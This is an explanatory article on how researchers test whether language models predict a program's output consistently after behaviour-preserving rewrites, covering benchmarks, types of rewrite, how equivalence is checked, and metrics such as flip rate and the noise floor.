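# Prediction Stability of Language Models When Programs Are Rewritten Without Changing Their Behaviour

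## What is tested when a model is asked about a rewritten program?

A large language model is trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. That text includes computer code, and programmers now use such models to write, repair and explain software. One way to test how well a model follows code is to show it a short program and an input, and ask what the program will return. Researchers call this task output prediction. The model must answer by reading the program, without running anything.

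In a stricter form of the test, the researcher rewrites the program so that it looks different but behaves exactly as before, asks again, and compares the two answers. The comparison is meant to show whether the model's answers depend on what a program does or on how it looks.

### Predicting an output

A small Python function, given as a sample question in *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), shows what the task involves. The explanations after each # are not in the original.

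```python
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")   # cut every "a" off the right-hand end
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")   # then cut every "e" off the right-hand end
    return string
```

`f("xxxxaaee")` returns "xxxxaa". The text ends in "e", so the first step finds no "a" at the end and removes nothing. The second step removes the two e's. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered "xxxx", which would be right if the two steps ran in the opposite order.

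The task is appealing because each question has exactly one right answer and a computer can find it. Gu and colleagues put the model's answer into a line of code asserting that the function's result equals it, then run the line. The answer is correct if the assertion passes, so nobody has to judge the wording of an explanation. *CRUXEval-X* (2024), a benchmark that extends this kind of question to many programming languages, argues that the result matters because writing, repairing and translating code all depend on understanding how code executes.

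Gu and colleagues argue that a good model of code should be able to follow a few simple steps, as a strong programmer can. They accept that nobody needs a language model to predict outputs, because a Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, does so perfectly. They also note that, among models without specialised further training, those that write code well tend to predict outputs well. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.89 across models between scores for writing code and scores for predicting its output.

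However, a model that gets better at writing code does not always get better at predicting outputs. WizardCoder, made by further training Code Llama 34B, raised the score on a standard code-writing test from 53.7% to 73.2%, but Gu and colleagues found that it was not significantly better than Code Llama at predicting outputs. Output prediction therefore measures something that code-writing scores can miss, and it is not a general measure of programming ability.

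### Same behaviour, different text

A program's syntax is the arrangement of words and symbols in its text, and its semantics is what that text makes a computer do. Two programs can differ in syntax but have the same semantics. For example, if `string_x` is changed to `banana` throughout the function above, the text is different but the function still returns the same result for every input.

A behaviour-preserving rewrite, or "rewrite" for short, changes a program's code without changing what the program does. Other terms for this are "semantics-preserving mutation" and "meaning-preserving transformation". Each rewritten version of a program is called a variant. Some rewrites change only names, while others restructure a loop or a condition.

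The test compares a model's answers about an original program P and a variant P′, where P(x) = P′(x) for every input x. Let M(P, x) be the model's answer when it is given P and x. If the model reaches its answers by correctly following what each program does, then M(P, x) = M(P′, x). If the two answers differ, at least one must be wrong, because the question has only one right answer, but matching answers can also both be wrong.

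The second question is useful because a model can answer the first correctly in several ways. The function name `isAcronym` indicates the function's purpose, so a model could guess the result from the name and the input without reading the body. A well-known contest problem may appear in the training data along with its solutions. Accuracy on the original programs is not enough to distinguish these possibilities from grounded reasoning, which means reaching the answer by following what the program does. A rewrite keeps the right answer the same but changes some of the other cues. If a model's accuracy falls when only a name changes, the name was affecting its answers in some way.

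A changed answer shows that a model is sensitive to the program's text, but that alone doesn't establish that the model was never following the program. A model that traces a program step by step can still make mistakes, and it may make more of them when the rewritten version is longer or harder to read.

### One function, one new name

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, of the University of Oxford, open with a case that shows the test at its smallest. The function solves a programming-contest problem: find the smallest possible sum of n different positive whole numbers, no two of which add up to a given target. (Again, the remarks are explanations.)

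```python
def minPossibleSum(n, target):
    i = 1
    arr = {1}                  # a set that starts with one member, the number 1
    while len(arr) < n:        # repeat as long as the set has fewer than n members
        i += 1
        if target - i not in arr:
            arr.add(i)
    return sum(arr)            # add up the members
```

The question is what `minPossibleSum(n=1, target=1)` returns. The set starts with one member and n is 1, so the loop's condition, 1 < 1, is false. The loop never runs, `target` is never used, and the function returns 1.

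Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked two coding models this question. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder stated the loop's condition correctly but concluded that the loop would run once, which would add 2 to the set, and answered 3. The researchers told it that the answer was wrong, without giving the right one, and asked again. This time it worked out that 1 < 1 is false and answered 1. SemCoder, whose training included written walk-throughs of programs as they execute, answered 1 on the first attempt. Its walk-through of this call was correct, although it began with a wrong description of what the function computes in general.

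Orvalho and Kwiatkowska then renamed the variable `arr` to `eAJMfVcq` and changed nothing else. The loop still never runs and the answer is still 1, but both models now got it wrong and gave faulty reasoning. They write that the failure persisted through five rounds of feedback. That can only apply to Qwen2.5-Coder, because their description of the set-up lists SemCoder among the models that could not take a second question.

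SemCoder's first answer went from right to wrong, a kind of change called a flip. Qwen2.5-Coder did not flip, since its first answer was wrong both times, but with the new name it no longer recovered after a hint. This is only one program with one random name, and language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. To learn whether the new name caused these changes, a researcher needs to test many programs and measure how often answers change when the program stays the same.

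### The two benchmarks

Most of the evidence on how well models predict the output of rewritten programs comes from two collections of Python programs. The collections differ in ways that affect what a rewrite can disturb.

CRUXEval, published in January 2024, contains 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output. To generate them, Gu and colleagues asked Code Llama 34B, a coding model from Meta, to write functions that each used one of 69 standard operations on text, lists or dictionaries (tables that pair keys with values), along with five test inputs per function. This produced about 102,000 functions. To keep only those that a good programmer could work through in a minute or so without notes, they removed functions that involved decimal arithmetic, calculations on two large numbers, long running times or randomness. They then drew 800 at random from the rest. They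 estimate that this random selection shifts a single model's score by about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The other collection is the code-execution part of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that also covers writing and repairing code. Jain and colleagues started with about 2,000 correct solutions that people had submitted to LeetCode, a website that runs programming contests. They applied similar filters, keeping programs of 100 to 500 characters that finish in roughly a thousand elementary steps. This left 479 questions from 85 contest problems, with at most six per problem. The questions are not fully independent, because several may concern different solutions to the same problem, and a model that recognises the problem has an advantage on all of them.

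*CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that function names differ in how much they reveal across benchmarks. Every function in CRUXEval is named `f`, which reveals nothing. LiveCodeBench keeps the names from the contest problems, such as `minimumPossibleSum`, and its programs are structurally more complex, with nested functions and calls to outside libraries. Renaming a function therefore removes a clue in LiveCodeBench but almost nothing in CRUXEval, where only the names inside the function can carry a hint.

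Both collections are public and old by the standards of the field, so models trained since their release may already have seen the programs. Jain and colleagues found signs of such exposure as early as 2024. The scores of DeepSeek's coding model fell sharply on LeetCode problems that appeared after August 2023, just before the model's release. This happened in both output prediction and code writing. The benchmarks have also become much easier for the best models. In January 2024 GPT-4 answered 63% of CRUXEval's output questions correctly when it had to answer immediately, and about 82% when it could write out its working first. By the end of 2025 the leading models that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested got nearly every unmodified LiveCodeBench question right. At that level the original questions hardly distinguish strong models from one another, which makes rewritten ones more interesting.

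### Where the method comes from

Software engineers worked out the logic of this comparison long before anyone applied it to language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses the problem that testers often lack an oracle, which is a practical way of checking whether an output is correct. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the tester still does not know the true distance. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews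 93 studies that combine this method with language models. A typical check is whether a model that labels sentences as positive or negative keeps its label when a synonym replaces one word. Predicting a program's output can be tested in the same way, but here an oracle exists, because running the program gives the right answer. If a model gives different answers for the original and rewritten programs, a researcher can therefore tell which answer is wrong, or whether both are.

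In 2020 a group centred on the University of Houston applied the idea to neural networks that read code. These were small, specialised systems, now outdated, whose only task was to predict the name of a method (a function in Java) from its body. Rabin and Alipour (2020), in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, tested two of them, code2vec and code2seq, on about 4.1 million variants. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, added a third, GGNN, and measured the share of variants for which the prediction changed. In their opening example, code2vec correctly names a method `compareTo`, then predicts `getCount` once the variable `other` is renamed `var0`. Across their datasets, renaming a single variable changed 45% of code2vec's predictions, 48% of code2seq's and 33% of GGNN's.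 Many of the predictions that changed had been wrong to begin with. Depending on the rewrite and the dataset, GGNN changed between 2% and 9% of its correct predictions and between 31% and 62% of its incorrect ones. These figures are not a baseline for present-day models, and the task also differs from output prediction. People choose method names, and the variable names inside a method are fair evidence of what a programmer would have called it, so a changed prediction need not be a failure to follow the code. This does not apply to output prediction, because renaming a variable consistently has no effect on what the function returns.

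## Which rewrites are used, and do they really preserve behaviour?

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 different rewrites from 28 publications. Variable renaming is the most common and appears in 25 of the publications, while many of the others appear in only one or two. Studies of output prediction mostly use a small part of that list.

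The function below, with which Orvalho and Kwiatkowska illustrate their own five rewrites, adds up the even numbers in a list.

```python
def f(nums):
    sum = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:     # n % 2 is the remainder when n is divided by 2
            sum += n
        else:
            sum += 0
    return sum
```

For `f([1, 2, 3, 4])`, a reader goes round the loop four times, adds 0, 2, 0 and 4, and gets 6.

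Rewriting tools usually convert a program into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, then change the tree and convert it back into text. The conversion alone can remove comments and alter spacing. Lam and colleagues therefore converted the original programs to trees and back in the same way, so that formatting differences could not explain a changed answer.

### Renaming

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska rename variables to random strings, as they did with `arr` in `minPossibleSum`. In the even-number function, `sum` becomes `uoWIfiQc` in all four places where it occurs, for example:

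```python
sum += n          # before
uoWIfiQc += n     # after
```

Someone who executes the renamed function by hand does the same additions in the same order and loses only the hint that the variable holds a total.

Random strings also hardly ever occur as names in real code. If a model's answer changes, the cause could be the loss of the old name's hint or the strangeness of the new name. Lam and colleagues instead use neutral placeholders such as `Var_1`. These remove the hint and look fairly ordinary, although a reader can easily confuse `Var_3` with `Var_4` in a longer program.

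Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, take a third approach. They draw replacement names from those used in 50 large Python projects, choosing common names more often. For example, `sum` might become `path`, a familiar name that is out of context and may suggest the wrong meaning.

Synonyms preserve more of a name's meaning than any of these. In *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair*, De Koning (2025) asked a language model for a replacement that fitted the surrounding code, so `total` became `result`, which kept most of the original name's hint about its purpose.

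Two studies that both report on "renaming" may therefore have tested quite different things, and the same problem arises with other rewrites. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), which concerns tools that look for pieces of code that do the same thing, compared different ways of building the same type of rewrite. These different versions could expose different errors even when they made the same number of edits in the same places.

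### Conditions and constants

Mirroring a comparison exchanges its two sides:

```python
if n % 2 == 0:      # before
if 0 == n % 2:      # after
```

Swapping the two sides of a comparison gives the reader the same work in a less usual order. For "greater than", the operator must also change, so `a > b` becomes `b < a`.

Swapping the branches of an if-else statement adds a negation:

```python
if not n % 2 == 0:
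    sum += 0
else:
    sum += n
```

When `n` is 1, the comparison is false, `not` makes the condition true, and the first branch adds 0. The additions stay the same, but the reader must also apply `not` correctly on every pass.

De Morgan's laws, two rules of logic, allow a program to exchange "and" for "or" by adding negations: `A and B` is equivalent to `not (not A or not B)`, and `A or B` to `not (not A and not B)`. The running function contains neither word, so it needs a slightly longer condition to serve as an example:

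```python
if n % 2 == 0 and n > 0:                   # before
if not (not n % 2 == 0 or not n > 0):      # after
```

The rewritten condition has three negations to track. Without the outermost one, the condition is true exactly when it should be false. *MuCoCo* (Chua, Lwin and Soremekun, 2026) leaves out this negation when stating the rules as formulas but includes it in the example programs.

Chua and colleagues also split constants, for instance writing 5 as `4 + 1`. In the running function, `n % 2` becomes `n % (1 + 1)`, so each pass also computes a trivial sum. The brackets are needed because Python would evaluate `n % 1 + 1` as the remainder of `n` divided by 1, plus 1. That equals 1 for every whole number, so the function would treat no number as even and always return 0.

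### Loops and dead code

A `for` loop hands the reader each item in turn. A `while` loop repeats as long as a condition holds, so the converted program has to keep its own place in the list:

```python
def f(nums):
    sum = 0
    i = 0                       # position in the list, counting from 0
    while i < len(nums):
        n = nums[i]             # look up the item at that position
        if n % 2 == 0:
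            sum += n
        else:                   # odd numbers add nothing
            sum += 0
        i += 1                  # move on to the next position
    return sum
```

For a list of four items, the reader now has to track an index through five checks against the list's length, four look-ups and four increments, none of which were visible in the original program.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's last rewrite, partial loop unrolling, starts from a `while` loop. It stops the loop early and writes out the final one or two passes separately:

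```python
def f(nums):
    sum = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums) - 1:    # stop one item early
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            sum += n
        else:                   # the loop body is the same as before
            sum += 0
        i += 1
    if len(nums) > i:           # deal with the last item, if there is one
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            sum += n
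        else:                   # a second copy of the same steps
            sum += 0
    return sum
```

The extra `if` protects against an empty list, which has no last item. The unrolled version takes the reader hardly any more work than the `while` version, but it is much longer. The original has 8 lines, the `while` version 11 and the unrolled version 17.

Dead code is code that never affects the result. In the running function it could go just before the last line:

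```python
    if False:
        sum = 100       # never runs
    return sum
```

Lam and colleagues insert branches that never run, functions that the program never calls, and variables outside the function that share a name with variables inside it. To recognise that a branch never runs, the reader only has to notice that its condition can't be true. For the variables, the reader needs to know that Python treats the two with the same name as separate.

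### False statements about the program

Lam and colleagues also add false comments and print statements. They had GPT-4o write the messages, then checked by hand that each one contradicted the code. In the running example, such a comment might claim that the condition `n % 2 == 0` is never true. Another type gives a plausible but wrong hint about the result.

Python ignores comments, so adding one is about the safest way to rewrite a program without changing its behaviour. But while replacing a name with a placeholder removes information, a false comment adds information that contradicts the code. Programmers normally write comments to help the reader, so a model that could have traced the code correctly may rely on the comment instead. That is a real weakness, but the resulting wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model cannot follow the program. It therefore makes little sense to average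 results for false comments with those for renaming or loop conversion.

Adding a misleading print statement doesn't change the value a function returns, but the statement does run and print text. The rewrite therefore preserves behaviour only if printed output doesn't count as behaviour.

### Defining and checking equivalence

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that repair software, defines preserved behaviour strictly. The original and the variant must return the same value or raise the same exception (Python's term for an error that interrupts a program) and have the same effects on the outside world. If one stops, the other must stop too.

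In symbols, let ⟦P⟧(x) stand for everything observable when program P runs on input x: its result or exception, its outside effects, and whether it stops. A rewrite T is behaviour-preserving if

⟦T(P)⟧(x) = ⟦P⟧(x)

for every program P to which T applies and every input x. By this standard an added print statement does not preserve behaviour. Output prediction usually needs only the part of the definition that concerns results.

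Nobody can run a program on every possible input, so most researchers check rewrites on a finite set of tests. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska define a variant as equivalent if it gives the expected output for every example in the test suite. Chua et al. also run each variant on the benchmark's tests, while Lam et al. and Spiess et al. use the inputs that come with the original program.

Suppose someone unrolling the loop above mistakenly wrote `sum += n` in the last `else` branch. On `[1, 2, 3, 4]` the faulty variant still returns 6, because the last number is even and the faulty line never runs. On `[1, 2, 3]` it returns 5 instead of 2. Someone who tested only the first list would wrongly conclude that the variant is equivalent to the original.

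For output prediction, it is less serious that the two programs may differ on inputs the researchers haven't tested. If the model has to predict the result for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and the researchers have run the variant on that list, they know the right answer and can mark the model's answer correctly. Differences on other inputs become a bigger problem if a study asks about new inputs, or about what a function does in general.

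Larger test suites give stronger evidence. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 rewrites separately, wherever it fitted, to three large Python projects with almost 43,000 tests between them, and no test outcome changed. They acknowledge that this is "not a proof of equivalence", since tests cover only part of what a program can do. They also combined several rewrites in each variant without retesting every variant, reasoning that a chain of behaviour-preserving steps preserves behaviour. This is true if each step is safe, but they tested each rewrite on unmodified code, and later rewrites in a chain are applied to code that earlier ones have changed.

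Checking is even more important when software generates the rewrites as well as applying them. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) describes a system that discards a generated rewrite if it changes the behaviour of any of its validation programs.

A proof covers all inputs at once, and for some rewrites it is short. For example, replacing `if c: A else: B` with `if not c: B else: A` preserves behaviour whatever A and B contain, because both versions evaluate `c` once, then run A if it is true and B if it is false.

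Most rewrites preserve behaviour only under certain conditions, which the proof must include. Changing `a == b` to `b == a` is safe for whole numbers, but Python lets programmers define `==` for their own types, and those definitions can give a different result when the two sides are swapped.

### How often published rewrites fail

Hort and colleagues tried to reuse shared rewrites to improve language models that look for security flaws in C and C++ functions. They took 39 rewrites from four of the publications, applied each to real functions, and examined up to 20 of the results for each by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 changed the behaviour of at least one function.

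One of the failures moves the declaration of a variable into the loop that uses it:

```c
/* before */
unsigned i;
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();

/* after */
for (unsigned i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();
```

In the second version, `i` exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop uses a variable that is out of scope. The rewrite would have been valid if the function had only one loop.

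A single bad result was enough to exclude a rewrite, so the exclusion of 23 out of 39 does not mean that 59% of variants are faulty. Some rewrites failed on unusual code that their inventors may never have encountered. The 16 that passed might still change a program's behaviour. If a rewrite goes wrong on one function in twenty, a check of 20 randomly chosen functions would miss it about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

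The audit provides little direct evidence about Python, but it is relevant to how far we should trust rewrites borrowed from earlier work. None of the rewrites from NatGen, a collection by Chakraborty and colleagues, passed the audit. Spiess and colleagues follow Chakraborty and colleagues for their operand swaps, branch swaps, loop conversions and dead code. However, they work in Python and run each variant on the original input, which would reveal any change in the result for that input.

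### A Python loop that never ends

Python has traps of its own. This CRUXEval function, which Chua and colleagues use as an example for splitting constants, adds items to a list while looping over its positions:

```python
def f(nums):
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        if nums[i] % 3 == 0:
            nums.append(nums[i])    # add a copy to the end of the list
    return nums
```

Converting the loop in the same way as before seems harmless:

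```python
def f(nums):
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums):
        if nums[i] % 3 == 0:
            nums.append(nums[i])
        i += 1
    return nums
```

For `f([1, 3])`, the original evaluates `range(len(nums))` once, before the loop starts, so it visits only positions 0 and 1. Position 0 holds 1, which is not a multiple of 3. Position 1 holds 3, so the loop appends another 3. The loop then ends, and the function returns `[1, 3, 3]`.

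The variant does the same at positions 0 and 1. But it rechecks the list's length before each pass, and the list now has three items, so it continues to position 2. There it reads the new 3 and appends another. This repeats at each new position, so the loop never ends. On `[1, 2]`, neither version appends anything and both return `[1, 2]`, so a test on that input alone would miss the fault.

Storing the length before the loop begins fixes this. It would break a loop of the form `for n in nums`, though, because Python also visits items added while that loop runs. A conversion tool therefore has to distinguish the two kinds of loop.

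Other rewrites need similar care:

- **Reordering a sum.** `+` also joins pieces of text, and then the order matters: `"kefp7" + "19"` is `"kefp719"`, but `"19" + "kefp7"` is `"19kefp7"`. In another of their examples, Chua and colleagues reorder the sum of two numbers and leave a join on the same line alone.
- **Mirroring a comparison.** Python evaluates the left side first. With `nums = [1, 2]`, the condition `nums.pop() > nums.pop()` removes 2, then 1, and is true. Mirroring gives `nums.pop() < nums.pop()`, which also removes 2 first and is false. De Koning, who works in Java, mirrors comparisons only if neither side assigns a value to a variable.
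- **Loops that skip ahead.** `continue` jumps straight to the next pass. In a converted loop it can jump over `i += 1`, and the program then examines the same item for ever. De Koning's tool inserts the increment before every `continue`.
- **Dead code.** The contest function `minPossibleSum` ends by calling Python's built-in `sum`. If someone inserts `if False: sum = 100` into it, Python treats `sum` as a variable throughout the function, even though the assignment never runs. The final line then fails because the variable has no value.

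### Coverage

A rewrite applies only to programs that contain something for it to change. Its coverage is the share of a benchmark's programs it applies to. The table compares the even-number function with the `rstrip` function from CRUXEval shown earlier.

| Rewrite | What the program must contain | Even-number function | `rstrip` function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | a name that is safe to change | yes | yes |
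| Dead code | nothing in particular | yes | yes |
| Mirroring | a comparison | yes | no |
| Branch swap | an `if` with an `else` | yes | no |
| `for` to `while` | a `for` loop | yes | no |
| Unrolling | a `while` loop with a suitable limit | after conversion | no |
| De Morgan | `and` or `or` | no | no |
| Constant splitting | a whole number | yes | no |

Some rewrites apply to far more programs than others. Of the 16 rewrites that Hort and colleagues kept, the four that applied to all 2,732 functions in their test set changed only spacing, comments or dead code. A rewrite of loop structures applied to 308 functions, or 11%, and two others applied to three functions each. In one of Chua and colleagues' experiments, random renaming produced 3,590 pairs of questions to compare, loop conversion 1,602 and constant splitting 1,362.

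A rewrite may apply to only some of the programs in a benchmark, which affects how to read a score. If it applies to 40 programs out of 100 and a model gets all 40 variants right, the model's accuracy on the variants is 100%. Dividing by all 100 programs would wrongly give 40%, and this mistake could account for much of the drop reported in the Oxford study.

The programs that a rewrite can change are not a random sample, so using the right denominator is still not enough. Loop unrolling applies only to programs with loops, and Spiess and colleagues found that models generally do worse when a run involves more loop and branch decisions. A fair comparison therefore measures the variants against the originals of the same programs.

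## How should a change of answer be counted?

Suppose a model answers questions about 100 programs, a researcher rewrites every program, and the model answers again. It gets 60 right before the rewrite and 60 right after it. The two scores do not reveal whether these are the same 60 programs. To find out, the researcher has to sort the programs by both results:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
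|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| **Original wrong** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The answers for 12 programs changed from right to wrong (losses), and the answers for another 12 changed from wrong to right (gains). The scores match only because the losses and gains happen to be equal.

### Measures from one comparison

Let R be the number of programs the model gets right both times, L the losses, G the gains, W the number it gets wrong both times, and N the total. The basic measures are:

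| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Net change | (G − L) / N | 0 |
| Flip rate | (L + G) / N | 24 / 100 = 24% |
| Loss rate | L / (R + L) | 12 / 60 = 20% |
| Gain rate | G / (G + W) | 12 / 40 = 30% |

Net change is accuracy on the variants, (R + G)/N, minus accuracy on the originals, (R + L)/N. The loss and gain rates have different denominators because a model can lose only answers it had right and gain only answers it had wrong.

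The accuracies before and after a rewrite limit the possible flip rate, but often not by much. If a model scores 60% both times, the flip rate could be anywhere from zero to 80%, the maximum occurring when 40% of answers change from right to wrong and 40% from wrong to right. If it scores 99% both times, the flip rate can't exceed 2%.

Net change also depends on the model's accuracy on the original programs. It equals the share of originals the model gets wrong times the gain rate, minus the share it gets right times the loss rate. Suppose two models both have loss and gain rates of 20%. If the first gets 30% of the originals right, its accuracy rises by 8 points (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20). If the second gets 90% right, its accuracy falls by 16 points. A model that gets every original right cannot improve at all. A bigger fall for the stronger model therefore does not by itself show that it is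 more sensitive to rewrites.

Flips in both directions can cancel in real data too. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edited logic puzzles in ways that left the correct answer unchanged. These edits alter the puzzle's logic, so they are not quite equivalent to behaviour-preserving rewrites. On one set of puzzles, the accuracy of Google's Gemma3-27B went from 81.2% to 82.1% after one edit, while its answers flipped on 16% of the edited puzzles. These percentages are consistent with 6 wrong answers becoming right and 5 right answers becoming wrong among 68 edited puzzles. The accuracy figures cover about 117 puzzles, because Thatikonda and colleagues reused the model's original answer wherever no edit was possible, which makes accuracy look steadier than it was on the edited puzzles alone.

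### Answers that change without a flip

A model can also replace one wrong answer with another. If the correct output is 6 and the model answers 7 for the original and 9 for the variant, its score is the same, but the rewrite has affected its answer. Suppose this happens on 10 of the 28 programs that the model got wrong both times. Then 34% of its answers changed, although the flip rate is still 24%.

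Someone who relies on a model's answers mainly cares about flips, but someone testing whether those answers depend only on a program's behaviour should count every change.

Chua and colleagues count every change and add a third category for invalid answers, which are empty, late or not in the required form. They call a pair of answers inconsistent if one is right and the other wrong, if both are wrong but different, or if only one is invalid. Their measure is

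inconsistency rate = inconsistent pairs / all pairs × 100.

In the example it would be 34%, assuming no answers were invalid. Chua and colleagues found roughly 22,000 inconsistencies across four coding tasks. Of these, 55.1% were flips between right and wrong, 44.5% were pairs of different wrong answers, and 0.4% involved an invalid answer. (Their text gives 44.05% for the pairs of wrong answers, but their counts give 44.5%.) Treating their inconsistency rate as a flip rate would therefore overestimate flips by a factor of nearly two.

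Some researchers leave correctness out altogether. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, define robustness as the average similarity between a model's outputs for the original and for the variant:

robustness = (1/n) Σ sim(oᵢ, oᵢ′).

If identical answers score 1 and different answers score 0, the example scores 66%. A model that answered "0" to every question would score 100%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also make edits that change a program's behaviour, and measure whether the model's output changes when it should.

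### Scores over many variants

Researchers often make several variants of each program, and there are two opposite ways to combine the results. One is to give the model credit if it is right at least once. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report the share of programs that a model got right only after a rewrite. Adding the share that it got right in the original form gives the portfolio score. If aᵢ₀ is 1 when the model is right about original program i and 0 when it is wrong, and aᵢ₁ to aᵢₖ are the same for its k variants, then

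portfolio score = (1/N) Σ max(aᵢ₀, aᵢ₁, …, aᵢₖ).

With the single variant in the example, the portfolio score is (48 + 12 + 12)/100 = 72%. The 12 losses don't lower it. A user could benefit from a high portfolio score only if they could pick out the right answer from several, and anyone who can do that by running the program doesn't need the prediction.

The other way is to give credit only if the model is right every time. Spiess and colleagues introduce program-level strict robustness, the share of programs for which a model correctly predicts the output for every tested input. They use it for changes to the input, with ten new inputs per program, but it works equally well for variants:

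strict robustness = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ₁ × aᵢ₂ × … × aᵢₙ).

One wrong answer makes the whole product zero. Applied to the original and the variant in the example, the measure gives 48%.

The portfolio score and strict robustness mean little without the number of answers per program, because adding variants can never lower the first or raise the second. If a model has an 80% chance of being right each time it answers, regardless of the program or how it is written, then after 11 independent answers per program its expected portfolio score is almost 100% and its expected strict robustness is 9%.

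### A case where accuracy rose

Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, provides an unusually complete set of counts. The task is not output prediction. Engineers use SystemVerilog to describe digital circuits and to write assertions, which are statements of what a circuit must do. Consider this simplified fragment:

```
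if (a) x = y;
else if (b) x = z;
```

The assertion for the second assignment must state that x equals z when a is false and b is true. If a model leaves out the condition that a is false, the assertion is wrong.

Aditi had two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, write assertions for 40 circuit descriptions containing 295 such assignments. The three rewrites reversed the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", replaced names with neutral ones such as `id_000`, and added redundant brackets. A program then checked whether each assertion was logically equivalent to the correct one. The paper does not list the gain rates, but they can also be calculated from the counts.

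| Model | Rewrite | Losses | Gains | Net change (points) | Loss rate | Gain rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Reordering | 19 | 11 | −2.9 | 9.7% | 13.1% | 10.7% |
| Qwen | Renaming | 21 | 18 | −1.0 | 10.2% | 20.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen | Brackets | 45 | 12 | −11.2 | 21.8% | 13.5% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek | Reordering | 24 | 38 | +5.0 | 16.1% | 29.0% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek | Renaming | 31 | 60 | +9.8 | 19.5% | 44.1% | 30.8% |
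| DeepSeek | Brackets | 43 | 31 | −4.1 | 27.0% | 22.8% | 25.1% |

After renaming, DeepSeek got 188 of the 295 assignments right, up from 159. These totals don't show that it also got 31 assignments wrong that it had previously got right, almost a fifth of its original successes. After reordering, its accuracy rose 5 points, but it lost 16% of its right answers. For Qwen, renaming appears to make almost no difference to accuracy, yet it changed whether the model was right on 39 assignments.

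Aditi read 30 of the losses to check that the scoring program had not created them. In 28, the new assertion was logically wrong or otherwise genuinely failed to meet the task's requirements. In the other two, both from DeepSeek, the model had merged several assignments into one assertion when the instructions required a separate assertion for each. Those two are format errors, and it's debatable whether a measure of understanding should include them.

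The losses and gains are facts about these particular runs. It is harder to say how many of them the rewrites caused.

### The noise floor

A model can change its answer when asked about the same program again. The rate of these flips is called the noise floor, and researchers can attribute only the flips above that rate to a rewrite.

The main source of this variation is deliberate random sampling. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Tokens with probabilities pᵢ at temperature 1 have probabilities proportional to pᵢ^(1/T) at temperature T. For example, two candidates with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. At temperature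 0 the model always picks the most probable token.

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should in principle make its answers repeatable. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A company that hosts a model processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then change too.

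Most published measurements of this variation come from tasks other than output prediction. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests at temperature 0 and reported distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. These figures count any change of wording, so they are little help in estimating how often a right answer becomes wrong.

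*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a measure closer to a flip rate. It tests whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmful requests, and compares a single response with the verdict from five runs. The single response and the verdict disagreed in 1.3% of cases at temperature 0, 7.2% at 0.7 and 9.7% at 1.0. Two single responses could disagree with each other up to twice as often, since either could differ from the five-run verdict.

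Stable total scores are not good evidence of a low noise floor, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. In *MemCode* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, six runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 on the same 1,540 questions gave total scores within 13 questions (0.84 percentage points) of each other. Many more answers could have flipped between right and wrong across those runs.

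### How many flips chance can produce

If a model has probability p of being right each time it is asked about a program, the chance that exactly one of two independent answers is right is 2p(1 − p), since either answer can be the right one. This chance of a flip is 2% when p = 0.99, 18% when p = 0.9 and 50% when p = 0.5.

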